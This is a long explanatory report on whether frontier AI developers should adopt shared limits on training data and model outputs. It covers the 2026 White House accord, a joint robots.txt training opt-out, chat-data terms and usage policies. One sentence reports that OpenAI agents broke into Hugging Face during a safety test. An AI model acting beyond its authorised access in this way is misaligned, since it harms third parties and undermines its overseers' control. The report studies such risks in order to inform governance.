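# Cooperation between large AI companies on shared safety limits, and the role of an independent think tank

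## The companies, their separate rules and the case for common ones

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their models answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The companies compete for customers, staff and capital, and each writes its own rules on what data it trains on and what its models may produce. In 2026 several of them began to discuss common rules, and six signed a joint pledge at the White House.

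Nobody keeps an official list of frontier developers. As of December 2026, the strongest models on public sale come from Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia (better known for its chips) also build models. These six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the accord the next day. Microsoft and Amazon also build models but did not sign. No Chinese developer signed either, though companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish capable models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and run.

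A rule for frontier developers has to define whom it covers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and have already run into this problem. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that the term "frontier model" is still vague and that Meta and many developers of open models will probably fall outside the first round of evaluations.

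### What each company writes for itself

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a company's models. It typically rules out help with weapons, fraud and sexual material involving children, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. Privacy terms cover what data the company collects from a customer's conversations, how long it keeps that data, and whether it may train later models on it.

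A safety framework sets out the safeguards a company promises to apply if its models develop dangerous capabilities. The company names a capability that would worry it, such as giving someone with ordinary scientific training real help in making a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter filters on answers or better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

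Some companies also publish a document describing how their models should behave, including what to refuse, whose instructions come first and how to handle contested questions. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Readers often confuse these documents with usage policies, which set rules for customers rather than for the model. A model can answer a request that breaks the usage policy or refuse one that the policy allows.

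A company can rewrite any of these when it likes, subject to privacy law and its contracts. California has begun to change that for safety frameworks. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by lead writer Scott Singer, Ziosi and eleven others, sets out the choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover and how detailed a framework must be. New York and Illinois have followed with similar schemes. These laws open the frameworks to inspection but don't make them alike.

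### Shared limits and four degrees of cooperation

A shared limit is a rule on data or outputs that several competing developers agree to follow in the same form. Data limits cover what a developer may collect, keep or train on, and output limits cover what a model may produce or help a user do.

The hardest requirement is that companies adopt a limit in the same form. Large US developers already ban help with biological weapons, but each defines the limit in its own words, tests for it in its own way and decides alone when to change it. Their rules are similar, but the companies have not agreed on a common one. Once they do, a company can defect, which means breaking the shared limit while the others keep it.

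Companies can cooperate a good deal without setting a shared safety limit, and they can also go further than setting one. Sharing information is the least demanding form of cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models. In 2025 the Forum got its members to agree to tell one another about threats and weaknesses they discover, but a member that learns of a weakness doesn't have to act on it.

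Companies that use the same test cooperate more closely, but each still decides separately what to do about a bad result. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing how well advanced models can hack. If several companies submit their models, the government can compare the results. Outsiders are less able to do so, because the White House had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

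A shared limit requires the next degree of cooperation, in which companies adopt the same rule. In December 2026 the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment to hire an auditor is the same for all six, but the standards are internal, so each company could meet the deadline with different ones. Neither commitment yet limits data or outputs.

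Companies give up the most when they jointly slow or withhold a product, because they lose revenue and perhaps their lead. For example, two developers could agree that neither would release a model above some level of hacking ability until both had safeguards that a third party accepted. The four points of the accord include nothing like this. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that his company would slow down. But this would be unilateral restraint, which doesn't oblige OpenAI's rivals to do anything in return.

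### The case for common rules

A careful AI company has a direct interest in how careful its competitors are, because one company's failure can affect the others. In 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and code, during a safety test. Duball credits the hack with starting the safety push that led to the accord, which bound OpenAI's competitors as much as OpenAI.

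The public has a larger stake in common rules. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, argued after the signing that a race between developers leads to unsafe decisions and that Americans suffer the consequences. He wants liability, regulation and an end to the race, and thinks nothing else will reduce the harm. He did not conclude that the companies should write common rules. His argument supports common rules of some kind, but makes voluntary ones look weak.

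Users refused by one company can also turn to another. Suppose five companies sell models of about equal ability, and four of them refuse to help with some dangerous task. A person determined to do the task only has to find the fifth. The safeguards against that person are then only as strong as the laxest company's, however strict the other four are, and those four lose a customer by refusing.

This argument holds only where the models are good substitutes for one another. If only one company's model can perform the dangerous task, that company's own limit is enough for as long as its lead lasts. And if a sixth developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, an agreement among the five will not stop anyone who can run that model.

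Common rules would also save work. Developers now write separate tests for largely the same dangers, and an outside tester has to learn each company's definitions before it can say whether one model is safer than another. According to 李, the planners of SAFA want a common scheme for qualifying auditors, so that a qualification would mean the same thing at every company. Being able to compare the companies is worth more than the money saved, which is probably small compared with what they spend on computing.

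### The case for leaving the rules separate

Nobody yet knows what good rules look like in this field, and letting each company set its own is one way to find out. The best evidence for this is the safety framework, which one company tried in 2023. Others copied and changed it, and two years later California passed a law based on the idea. Common rules written in early 2023 would probably not have included safety frameworks.

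Companies can also compete on safety, as carmakers do. A bank or a hospital may pay more for a model that leaks less data, and some researchers choose an employer by how it handles risk. If every company can show the same certificate, each gains less by exceeding its requirements. How much this matters depends on whether buyers can tell a safe model from a well-advertised one. Mostly they can't unless someone runs the same test on both, so competition on safety needs at least some cooperation.

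A more serious worry is that a mistaken shared rule binds every company. If one company's filter blocks legitimate medical questions, its users can switch to a rival, but if every company runs the same filter, users have no alternative and no rival's better results would expose the mistake. Ziosi and her co-authors call the timing problem an evidence dilemma: rules that come too early can entrench policies that do not work, while rules that come too late leave society open to serious harm.

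A bad rule may also benefit the companies that wrote it. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA will raise a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who may have little say in its standards.

Part of the disagreement goes away if a shared limit is only a minimum, because companies can then try stricter rules and advertise them. A minimum can still be mistaken, which is a reason to start with only a few, in areas where one failure would do great damage and users can easily switch models, and to set a date for reviewing each.

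People who want common rules still disagree about who should write them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the White House accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but finds that it leaves questions open. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, as Stan noted.

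### Five kinds of outside body

News reports use "institute", "auditor" and "standards body" loosely. What separates these bodies in practice is how much each can make a company do.

| Body | What it does | Examples | What it can demand of a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent think tank | Studies, drafts or checks rules, or brings the parties together, from outside the companies and the government | Carnegie Endowment, Cato Institute | Nothing |
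| Evaluator | Tests models | METR, Apollo Research | The access that the company grants |
| Auditor | Examines whether a company follows its stated rules | The firms that the accord's signatories promised to hire | The records and interviews that its contract, or a law, provides for |
| Industry body | Works on behalf of its member companies | Frontier Model Forum | What the members have agreed to |
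| Government institute | Tests models and advises the government | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | What the company agrees to submit, unless a law says more |

A think tank's lack of power is sometimes useful, because rivals will talk when nobody present can bind them. The Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts private policy discussions, ran the confidential talks behind the Dumfries House Principles, ten non-binding principles on AI. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) disclaims any intention to prescribe a regulatory system. Other think tanks work mainly by criticism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

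Evaluators and auditors are the easiest roles to confuse. An evaluator tests what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether the company followed its own written rules. A company with weak rules can therefore pass an audit and still sell a dangerous model. Under the White House statement of December 2026, the signatories are to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like an evaluator's job. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

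Some industry bodies are self-regulatory organisations, which an industry runs or funds to write rules for its members and check that they follow them. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the trade, but it has the backing of federal law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and a government agency supervises FINRA. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body on this model for AI in July 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), another Chinese financial report. Without similar legal backing, an AI version would have to rely on its members' consent.

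Neither of the two government institutes is a regulator, though both sound like one. The British one sits in the science and technology ministry and tests models by agreement with the companies. CAISI, in the US Department of Commerce, does similar work, though some of SAFA's planners doubt that it has the resources for the testing that frontier models now need. The wider American review is also voluntary. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House urged Meta to join in late June, when other developers were submitting models and Meta was not.

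This may not be entirely voluntary in practice. The MONITOR Act, a bill now before Congress, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A second proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which has also not become law, would let CAISI enforce limits on how fast capabilities grow.

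### Chronology

- 21 July 2023: Seven US companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the Bletchley Park summit and launches what is now its AI Security Institute.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies at the Seoul summit promise to publish safety frameworks.
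- June 2025: The US government turns its AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- Early June 2026: News outlets report the US order on voluntary 30-day reviews.
- 14 July 2026: Hassabis proposes a standards body on the FINRA model.
- Early August 2026: The White House finalises its voluntary testing framework.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for coordination on testing and auditing; The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reveals earlier talks.
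- 15 September 2026: OpenAI confirms the joint work, as told in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
- 22 September 2026: Twenty-one countries and the European Union call for international oversight of frontier AI.
- 24 September 2026: The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* breaks the news of SAFA.
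- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- 10 November 2026: Australia announces its plan, the subject of EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).
- 3 December 2026: The accord's signatories accept their first deadlines.
- 4 December 2026: The Ditchley Foundation publishes the Dumfries House Principles.

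## Common limits on the data companies collect and train on

A developer makes a language model in stages. It collects text from the web, licensed archives and its own products, then filters it. It trains the model on what remains (pretraining), then on smaller sets of examples that teach the model to follow instructions (fine-tuning). Once the model is on sale, the developer can use customers' conversations to train the next one. Limits on data can apply at any of these stages. Limits on collection are the easiest to monitor, because website owners can see when a company's software visits their sites, while nobody outside the company sees what goes into a training run.

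### Websites that refuse automated collection

The simplest data limit would bar companies from training on web pages whose owners object. Companies collect pages with programs called crawlers. Owners state their objections in a plain text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site, which a cooperative crawler reads before it fetches anything else. The crawler finds the group of rules that names it and applies the longest rule that matches the page's address. If no group names it, it uses the general group, which is marked with an asterisk. If that is missing too, it may fetch any page.

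A robots.txt file works only if whoever runs the crawler chooses to follow it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, standardised the format in 2022 and warned that its rules "are not a form of access authorization" (quoted in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026). If a crawler ignores the file, the server still sends the page unless the owner has put up a barrier such as a login or a firewall.

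Until recently, a site owner who wanted to refuse every developer also had to block each one separately, which meant knowing every crawler's name and keeping the list up to date. OpenAI treats a block on its crawler GPTBot as a refusal of training, and uses other names for its search crawler and for the program that opens pages ChatGPT users ask about. Anthropic separates the same three functions. A block on its training crawler, ClaudeBot, covers only the site's future material, so pages Anthropic collected earlier can stay in its training sets.

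On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single refusal that all four would read, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, set out the format in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. The owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group, but puts a purpose where the crawler's name would go:

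```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

These lines refuse training on the whole site except the press kit. Site owners have to add them deliberately. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a general asterisk group never triggers the new signal, so a site that already bars all crawlers with one has not yet used the signal.

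This is the closest frontier developers have come to setting a shared data limit themselves, though the four companies apply it differently. At Google, the refusal will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages. At Anthropic, a rule that names ClaudeBot overrides the general signal, so a site owner who once allowed ClaudeBot by name and now adds the general refusal has refused everyone except Anthropic. Microsoft will start recognising the signal on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year. OpenAI has promised only "the coming months", and Anthropic says it began on the day of the announcement and is extending recognition across its services.

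The signal has no official standing. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and people submit more than a thousand a year, according to Cooper (2026) in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. She thinks this may not matter, because the signal becomes the standard in practice if companies of this size read it and site owners adopt it.

The IETF's working group has moved more slowly. It could not reach consensus when its chairs called for final comments on earlier drafts, and it then pared back the contentious terms, according to an IETF meeting summary. The group's August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* by Keller and Thomson (2026), defines AI training as using material to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. Its definition of search excludes generated summaries. If two statements about the same material conflict,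 the stricter one applies. Whoever receives a preference still "has a choice whether to follow" it.

The four rivals probably agreed on this because they lose little data by it. They can treat an owner's silence as no objection, and most owners are silent. When Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026, 467 mentioned no AI crawler and only 18 blocked one that collects training data. Startups are an extreme case because they want attention. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Publishers object far more often. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey of 509 sites by the news-industry standards body IPTC, about half blocked at least one AI crawler and a quarter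 blocked more than twenty.

The signal also leaves out the uses that now matter most commercially. Cooper observes that it covers neither search nor inference, which here means using a page to answer a question when someone asks it. Google and Microsoft, which run almost the whole web search market, could have offered owners a simple way to accept search and refuse training in one statement, but they didn't. Google's older training opt-out did not keep pages out of AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Search Engine Journal reports that Google said it was exploring a way to opt out of these summaries on the same day in January 2026 that Britain's competition regulator opened a consultation on its conduct.

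Evidence on compliance is patchy, and most of it concerns these live requests. TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring, found that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached pages that the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the sites that named it, PPC Land (2026) reports. TollBit counts every such request as a bypass, even if the operator never promised to obey robots.txt. OpenAI makes no such promise for these requests, and warns in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" when a user has asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same position, while Anthropic promises that all three of its bots will obey the file. Digiday published a TollBit estimate that 30% of all AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 were bypasses, but this covers a wider set of bots, so comparing it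 with the European figure doesn't show a trend. Mehri and colleagues cite a controlled study in which compliance varied by type of crawler and fell as the instructions became stricter.

A server log can show whether a crawler fetched a page, but not whether the company trained on it, and the company may have obtained the same text from a public archive or a data broker. A site owner who doesn't want to rely on a company's promise has to block its crawler at the network. In September 2026, Cloudflare, whose network serves more than a fifth of web domains, began blocking training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, if the domain is new to its service. This works on crawlers Cloudflare can recognise, whether or not the companies running them have signed an agreement.

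### Copyrighted works and the European code

A copyright limit would forbid training on protected works without permission, or at least on works whose owners have objected. It overlaps with the rule on websites but covers a work wherever copies of it appear. A novelist who blocks crawlers on her own site gains little if a pirate library offers the same book.

In the European Union, an objection can have legal force. EU law lets anyone with lawful access copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) unless the owner has expressly reserved that right, for example in a machine-readable way. If the owner has reserved it, the developer needs permission. The European Commission (2026) restated this to the European Parliament in July and added that the EU's Court of Justice has yet to interpret the exception in the pending case C-250/25.

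The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, turns these duties into a common data rule. Independent experts drafted the code. Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the copyright chapter, signatories promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt, will not bypass paywalls, and will skip sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial infringers. They also promise to prevent their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training material and to give rightsholders a contact for complaints.

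As of 9 September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it complies with the law on copyright. Meta was not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, which applies to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. A purely private agreement has no such law behind it, so a company that leaves has no remaining obligations.

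Two gaps weaken the code as a shared limit. Signatories promise to follow robots.txt only for crawlers that they run or have others run on their behalf. If a signatory takes a dataset that someone else scraped independently, only the general law applies. Signatories must also respect other suitable machine-readable objections, but there is no settled list of which ones count. The Commission has promised such a list and a review of it at least every two years, according to SCL, a British society for technology law. In July 2026 the Commission was still working towards agreement on the list. How much a European owner gains by using the four companies' new signal will depend on whether the list includes it.

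In the United States, by contrast, courts are deciding case by case how far "fair use" permits training. In June 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In September Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Several developers now also buy licences from publishers.

All the companies would like legal certainty, but their other interests partly conflict. A developer that has paid for an archive gains if its rivals can't use the same material for free, and some news outlets already block every popular AI crawler except their licensee's. A company with its own store of videos or social media posts loses less from a strict rule than one that depends on the open web. Joint bargaining over licence fees might narrow these differences, but it would raise problems under competition law.

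### Users' conversations

A limit on conversation data would bar a company from training on consumers' chats without their clear agreement, or cap how long it may store those chats. It would apply after a model's release, when the company collects data to improve the next one. Such a limit would help protect privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and office quarrels, and a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data.

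The table lists the main consumer terms as of autumn and winter 2025. Companies revise these terms often, so each entry is accurate only for its date.

| Company and product | Trains on chats by default? | How long it keeps them | How a user opts out | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude (Free, Pro, Max) | The user chooses, but the switch was already on when existing users got the question | Up to five years if the user allows training, 30 days if not | Turn off model improvement in the privacy settings | October 2025 |
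| OpenAI, ChatGPT (Free, Plus) | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" under data controls | December 2025 |
| Google, Gemini app | Yes, for adults | 18 months unless the user changes the period; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen | Turn off "Keep Activity"; Google then keeps new chats for up to 72 hours | September 2025 |
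| Meta, Meta AI | Yes | No fixed period | No general switch in the United States; Europeans can file an objection | December 2025 |
| xAI, Grok | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | Turn off training in the data settings, or use private chat | December 2025 |

Where companies in this table let users choose whether their data is used for training, the default is to allow it. Storage periods vary much more, from three days to five years for what may be the same medical question. At Anthropic and Google, refusing training also shortens storage, while at OpenAI the two choices are separate.

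A court order can override even a firm promise about data storage. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. OpenAI had to continue doing this until late September. A shared storage limit would need an exception for such orders, and the companies would need to tell users about it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already apply the stricter rule to business customers, promising not to train on data from their main business services unless the customer agrees. They reached this position without any agreement among themselves, because customers such as banks won't sign contracts otherwise. Individual users lack that bargaining power and rarely change default settings.

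A shared consumer limit would therefore hurt all the companies, but some more than others. Chat data is worth more the more users a company has, so an opt-in rule would hurt the company with the most users most. A smaller rival might welcome that, but it might equally want the data to catch up. Violations would also be hard to detect, since the chats never leave the company's own machines. Of the five limits, companies are least likely to adopt this one on their own, and it most needs backing from a privacy regulator.

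### Scientific data that could help make weapons

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. A shared limit would forbid training on, for example, methods for making a virus more transmissible. Companies would apply it when they filter their text between collection and pretraining, the stage at which developers already try to remove child-abuse images. The alternative is to train on everything and then teach the model to refuse. Refusal training is weak protection for a model with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune the model to remove the refusals.

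*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes the best-known test of filtering. The researchers trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. The filter first ran a search for suspicious terms, which took little computation, and then applied a trained classifier to the documents the search had caught. The filtered models scored low on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing material. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this training, more than ten times what earlier protections added after training had withstood. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models'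 general ability.

A filtered model has not learned the dangerous facts, but it can still use them if someone pastes a paper into the conversation or connects the model to a search engine. Filtering also withholds the same knowledge from vaccine researchers and terrorists alike. The tested model, at 6.9 billion parameters, is much smaller than frontier models, which may be able to infer more of the missing information from the remaining data.

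Large developers have begun to filter training data too. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had screened hazardous biosecurity material out of the data for its open-weight gpt-oss models. In the same month, Anthropic reported an experiment in which filtering cut a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction by a third without harming its useful abilities. Each company chose its own filter, and neither can easily check the other's.

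The durability of data filtering is much less certain in specialised biology models, which learn from genetic and protein sequences, than in language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that filtering has been the preferred safeguard for such models. The developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. In earlier work, researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. This shows that fine-tuning can at least partly undo the filtering, but not how much the filtering had achieved, because nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

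In February 2026 a group of researchers proposed in the journal *Science* to restrict biological data at its source by sorting it into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", loosely modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open. Scientists could use a narrow band at the top, such as measurements linking changes in a dangerous virus to how well it spreads, only through controlled systems that record who has access. This would bind every developer, including those who would never join an industry agreement, but it would do little about data already on the internet. Scientists who share sequences freely during an outbreak also have reason to worry about which data would be restricted.

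AI companies have fairly similar interests in filtering text on enhancing pathogens out of their training data. Such text earns them almost nothing, filtering looks cheap, and a biological attack traced to one company's model would hurt them all. The strongest objection would come from developers that sell to drug companies and want virology in their models. The more exactly the companies publish what a shared filter removes, the more they help people looking for dangerous material. They could agree on categories in public and keep the detailed terms among a few trusted specialists, but this would make outside checking harder.

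### Outputs copied from a rival's model

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can also distill a model by sending it a great many questions and fine-tuning another model on the replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* cites Stanford's Alpaca as an early demonstration that the method works. The data limit would forbid this copying without permission, as the big US developers' terms of service already do.

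Terms of service have not stopped attempts to copy models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 6 April Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect such attempts.

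US officials estimate that the copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year. The Decoder calls this lost revenue, while Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) calls it lost profits, which would mean much greater harm. The figure depends on how many users of a cheap copy would otherwise have paid for the original, so it deserves little weight without the supporting calculation.

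Cooperation is easier here because the companies want the same thing and none of them has to give anything up. Warning a rival about a suspicious group of accounts doesn't reduce a company's sales, and it may help the rival block a copied model that would have undercut both. Pooling information also helps the companies spot a copier who spreads requests over three services and looks like an ordinary customer at each. Cooperation is harder on the limit on chats, because a company that complies gives up data and can only hope that its rivals are doing the same.

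How far this counts as safety work is debatable. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026) reports the companies' worry that imitations could threaten national security, and a copy may well gain a model's abilities without its safeguards. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the same effort as a way to protect the firms' commercial edge from rivals who are eroding their pricing power. The companies could have both motives. Website owners may also notice that companies which trained on the open web without asking now object when others train on their models' answers.

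The arrangement Bloomberg describes is only an exchange of information, and it targets outsiders. A shared limit would also require the three companies to promise not to train on one another's outputs, and to accept some way of checking. That agreement would be harder to keep, because the next suspicious accounts a company finds might belong to another member of the Forum.

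## Common limits on harmful outputs

Outsiders can test an output limit more easily than a data limit, because anyone with an account can send a model a request and read the answer. The companies also have a starting point, since their usage policies already forbid many outputs. These policies largely match on child sexual abuse material and on weapons that could kill large numbers of people, but they differ on most other subjects.

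### What the usage policies have in common

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) reviewed the policies of 30 developers and listed 127 distinct prohibited uses. Harm to children appeared in 21 of the policies and weapons in only seven. These counts cover only the dangers each company chose to name. They understate what the companies forbid, because all 30 policies also ban illegal content in general.

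*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) sorts 16 policies from nine developers into 13 sets and compares them with a single list of 314 risks. Twelve of the 13 sets mention child sexual abuse. Policies that agree on a broad category can still differ on the details. All 13 sets forbid harassment, but no company names more than six of the list's eleven kinds, which include threats, humiliation and trolling.

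*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. Only four of its fifteen categories appear in all five companies' terms: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety, and abuse of the platform. The coding is rough. The paper takes its categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, which makes those two look the most complete, and it marks Google as having no ban on privacy violations, although Google's policy had contained one since at least December 2024.

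The policies in force in December 2026 agree more than these counts suggest. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers xAI's chatbot Grok, all forbid sexual content involving children. Three name biological and chemical weapons. Google's doesn't mention weapons but bans help with violent extremism and instructions for making illegal substances. All four also forbid sexual images of real people made without their consent, a ban the companies adopted without any agreement. Only one of the 13 policy sets named such images in 2024.

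### Where they differ

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content for adults | No general ban | Bans all explicit content, including erotic chat | Bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification | No general ban |
| Political persuasion | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans deception and voter suppression, but not campaigning as such | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | No clause on elections |
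| Security research | Bans malicious hacking and unsolicited safety testing | Allows research that the system's owner has authorised | Bans malware and phishing; may make exceptions for science | Bans hacking; allows attacks on its safeguards only with its consent |
| Companion chatbots for minors | No ban, but forbids sexual or violent role-play with minors | No ban, but sets extra guidelines for products that serve minors | No clause | No clause, beyond the ban on sexualising children |
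| Suicide and self-harm | Bans promoting or facilitating it | Bans promoting or facilitating it; a qualified person must review mental-health diagnosis and treatment | Bans facilitating it | Bans promoting serious harm to human life, including the user's own |

Some of these differences are commercial. In July 2025 xAI released an image and video tool with a "spicy" mode that removes protections on adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*, while Anthropic bans even erotic chat. Neither company has much reason to adopt the other's rule, and a common rule on consensual adult material would do little for public safety.

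OpenAI and Anthropic once had similar rules on political content, but their rules now differ. In 2024, Klyman counted nine developers that banned political content such as campaigning, including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI still bans it, while Anthropic now bans deceptive practices instead, such as forging a candidate's statement or hiding who sponsored a message. A campaign could therefore use Claude, but not ChatGPT, to write an honest leaflet.

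Security research can mean using a model to find flaws in other software, or attacking the model itself to test its safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all restrict attacks on their own models without permission. Davidson and colleagues object that such terms block independent research on the models' weaknesses, and they propose a standard clause allowing genuine research with ethical oversight. A shared limit would need a similar clause, because outside testers could otherwise break a company's terms by checking whether it keeps the agreement.

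None of the four policies bans companion chatbots for teenagers. Grok offers AI companions, and Apple's store rates the Grok app as suitable from age 13. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on media, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026).

Usage policies tell users what not to do, so they are mostly unsuitable for someone in a mental-health crisis. Klyman points out that it makes little sense to hold a vulnerable person responsible for the answer a model gives when they turn to it for help. A useful rule would cover how the model responds and when the company alerts someone. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) compares six US companies' policies on passing users' conversations to the authorities. US law permits this in an emergency but doesn't require it, so any differences between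 the policies are the companies' own choices.

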